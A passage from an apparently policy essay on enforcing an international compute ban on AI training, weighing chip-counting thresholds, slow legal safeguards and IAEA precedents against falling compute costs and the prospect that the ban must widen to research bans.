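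5. Put safeguards into law, such as judicial review, inspectors general and public reports.

If its supporters are right about the danger, the ban easily satisfies the third guardrail, but it has more trouble with the first. Sastry and colleagues were thinking of runs of about 10^26 FLOP, which would have cost at least $100 million in cloud fees in 2024, far more than a university laboratory or a start-up could pay. At the same prices, a run at the ban's limit of 10^24 FLOP would cost about $1 million. As algorithms improve, the enforcer will eventually be unable to keep dangerous models out of reach without restricting small-scale computing.

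The legal safeguards are slow. The FDIC's inspector general took 11 months to report, and by then the agency had withdrawn its list. A review that slow would be useless against a training run that finishes in hours, but a mandate usually grows over years. Courts and inspectors general are therefore better suited to watching the enforcer than to helping it catch evaders.

### Grow, fail or buy time

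Some enforcement mandates have stayed narrow for decades. Governments have never amended the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA's inspectors still look only for misuse of nuclear material. Iraq's secret nuclear programme led the IAEA to seek wider access, and its powers grew, but its purpose stayed the same. A chip inspectorate might develop in the same way.

But the IAEA can use the same figure of 8 kg of plutonium for decades because nobody has found a way to make a bomb from less and less of it each year. The compute needed to train an AI system to a given level of capability does keep falling, and this is the best argument that a ban must expand or fail. Scher and colleagues in effect accept this argument, since they added research bans to an agreement that already controls chips.

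The argument applies more to the enforcement system as a whole than to each part of it. A weakly optimizing AI could keep counting chips while a separate agency, run by people and answerable to courts, restricts research. The AI's duties would stay narrow even though the state's control over research had grown a great deal. This arrangement also cannot stop the governments in charge from agreeing to use the chip register for something else. Weak optimization limits how hard the AI searches, not who controls it, so the AI would pursue a bad purpose in the same way as a good one.

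Sastry and colleagues think controls on computing may affect when dangerous abilities become available, and to whom, more than whether they do. They suggest that governments use the delay to prepare defences. On this view, the enforcer's owners don't have to choose between expanding it and letting it fail, because they can retire it once its limit no longer prevents anything important. Scher and colleagues reply that some threats, possibly including biological weapons, may be too hard to defend against, and that making superintelligence safe could take decades.

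How narrow the mandate can stay therefore depends on how long the ban has to last. Controlling only chips looks possible for a few years if the United States and China cooperate and the limit starts well below the dangerous level. A ban lasting several decades would also require effective bans on research, which would depend on interviews, informers and the good faith of governments.
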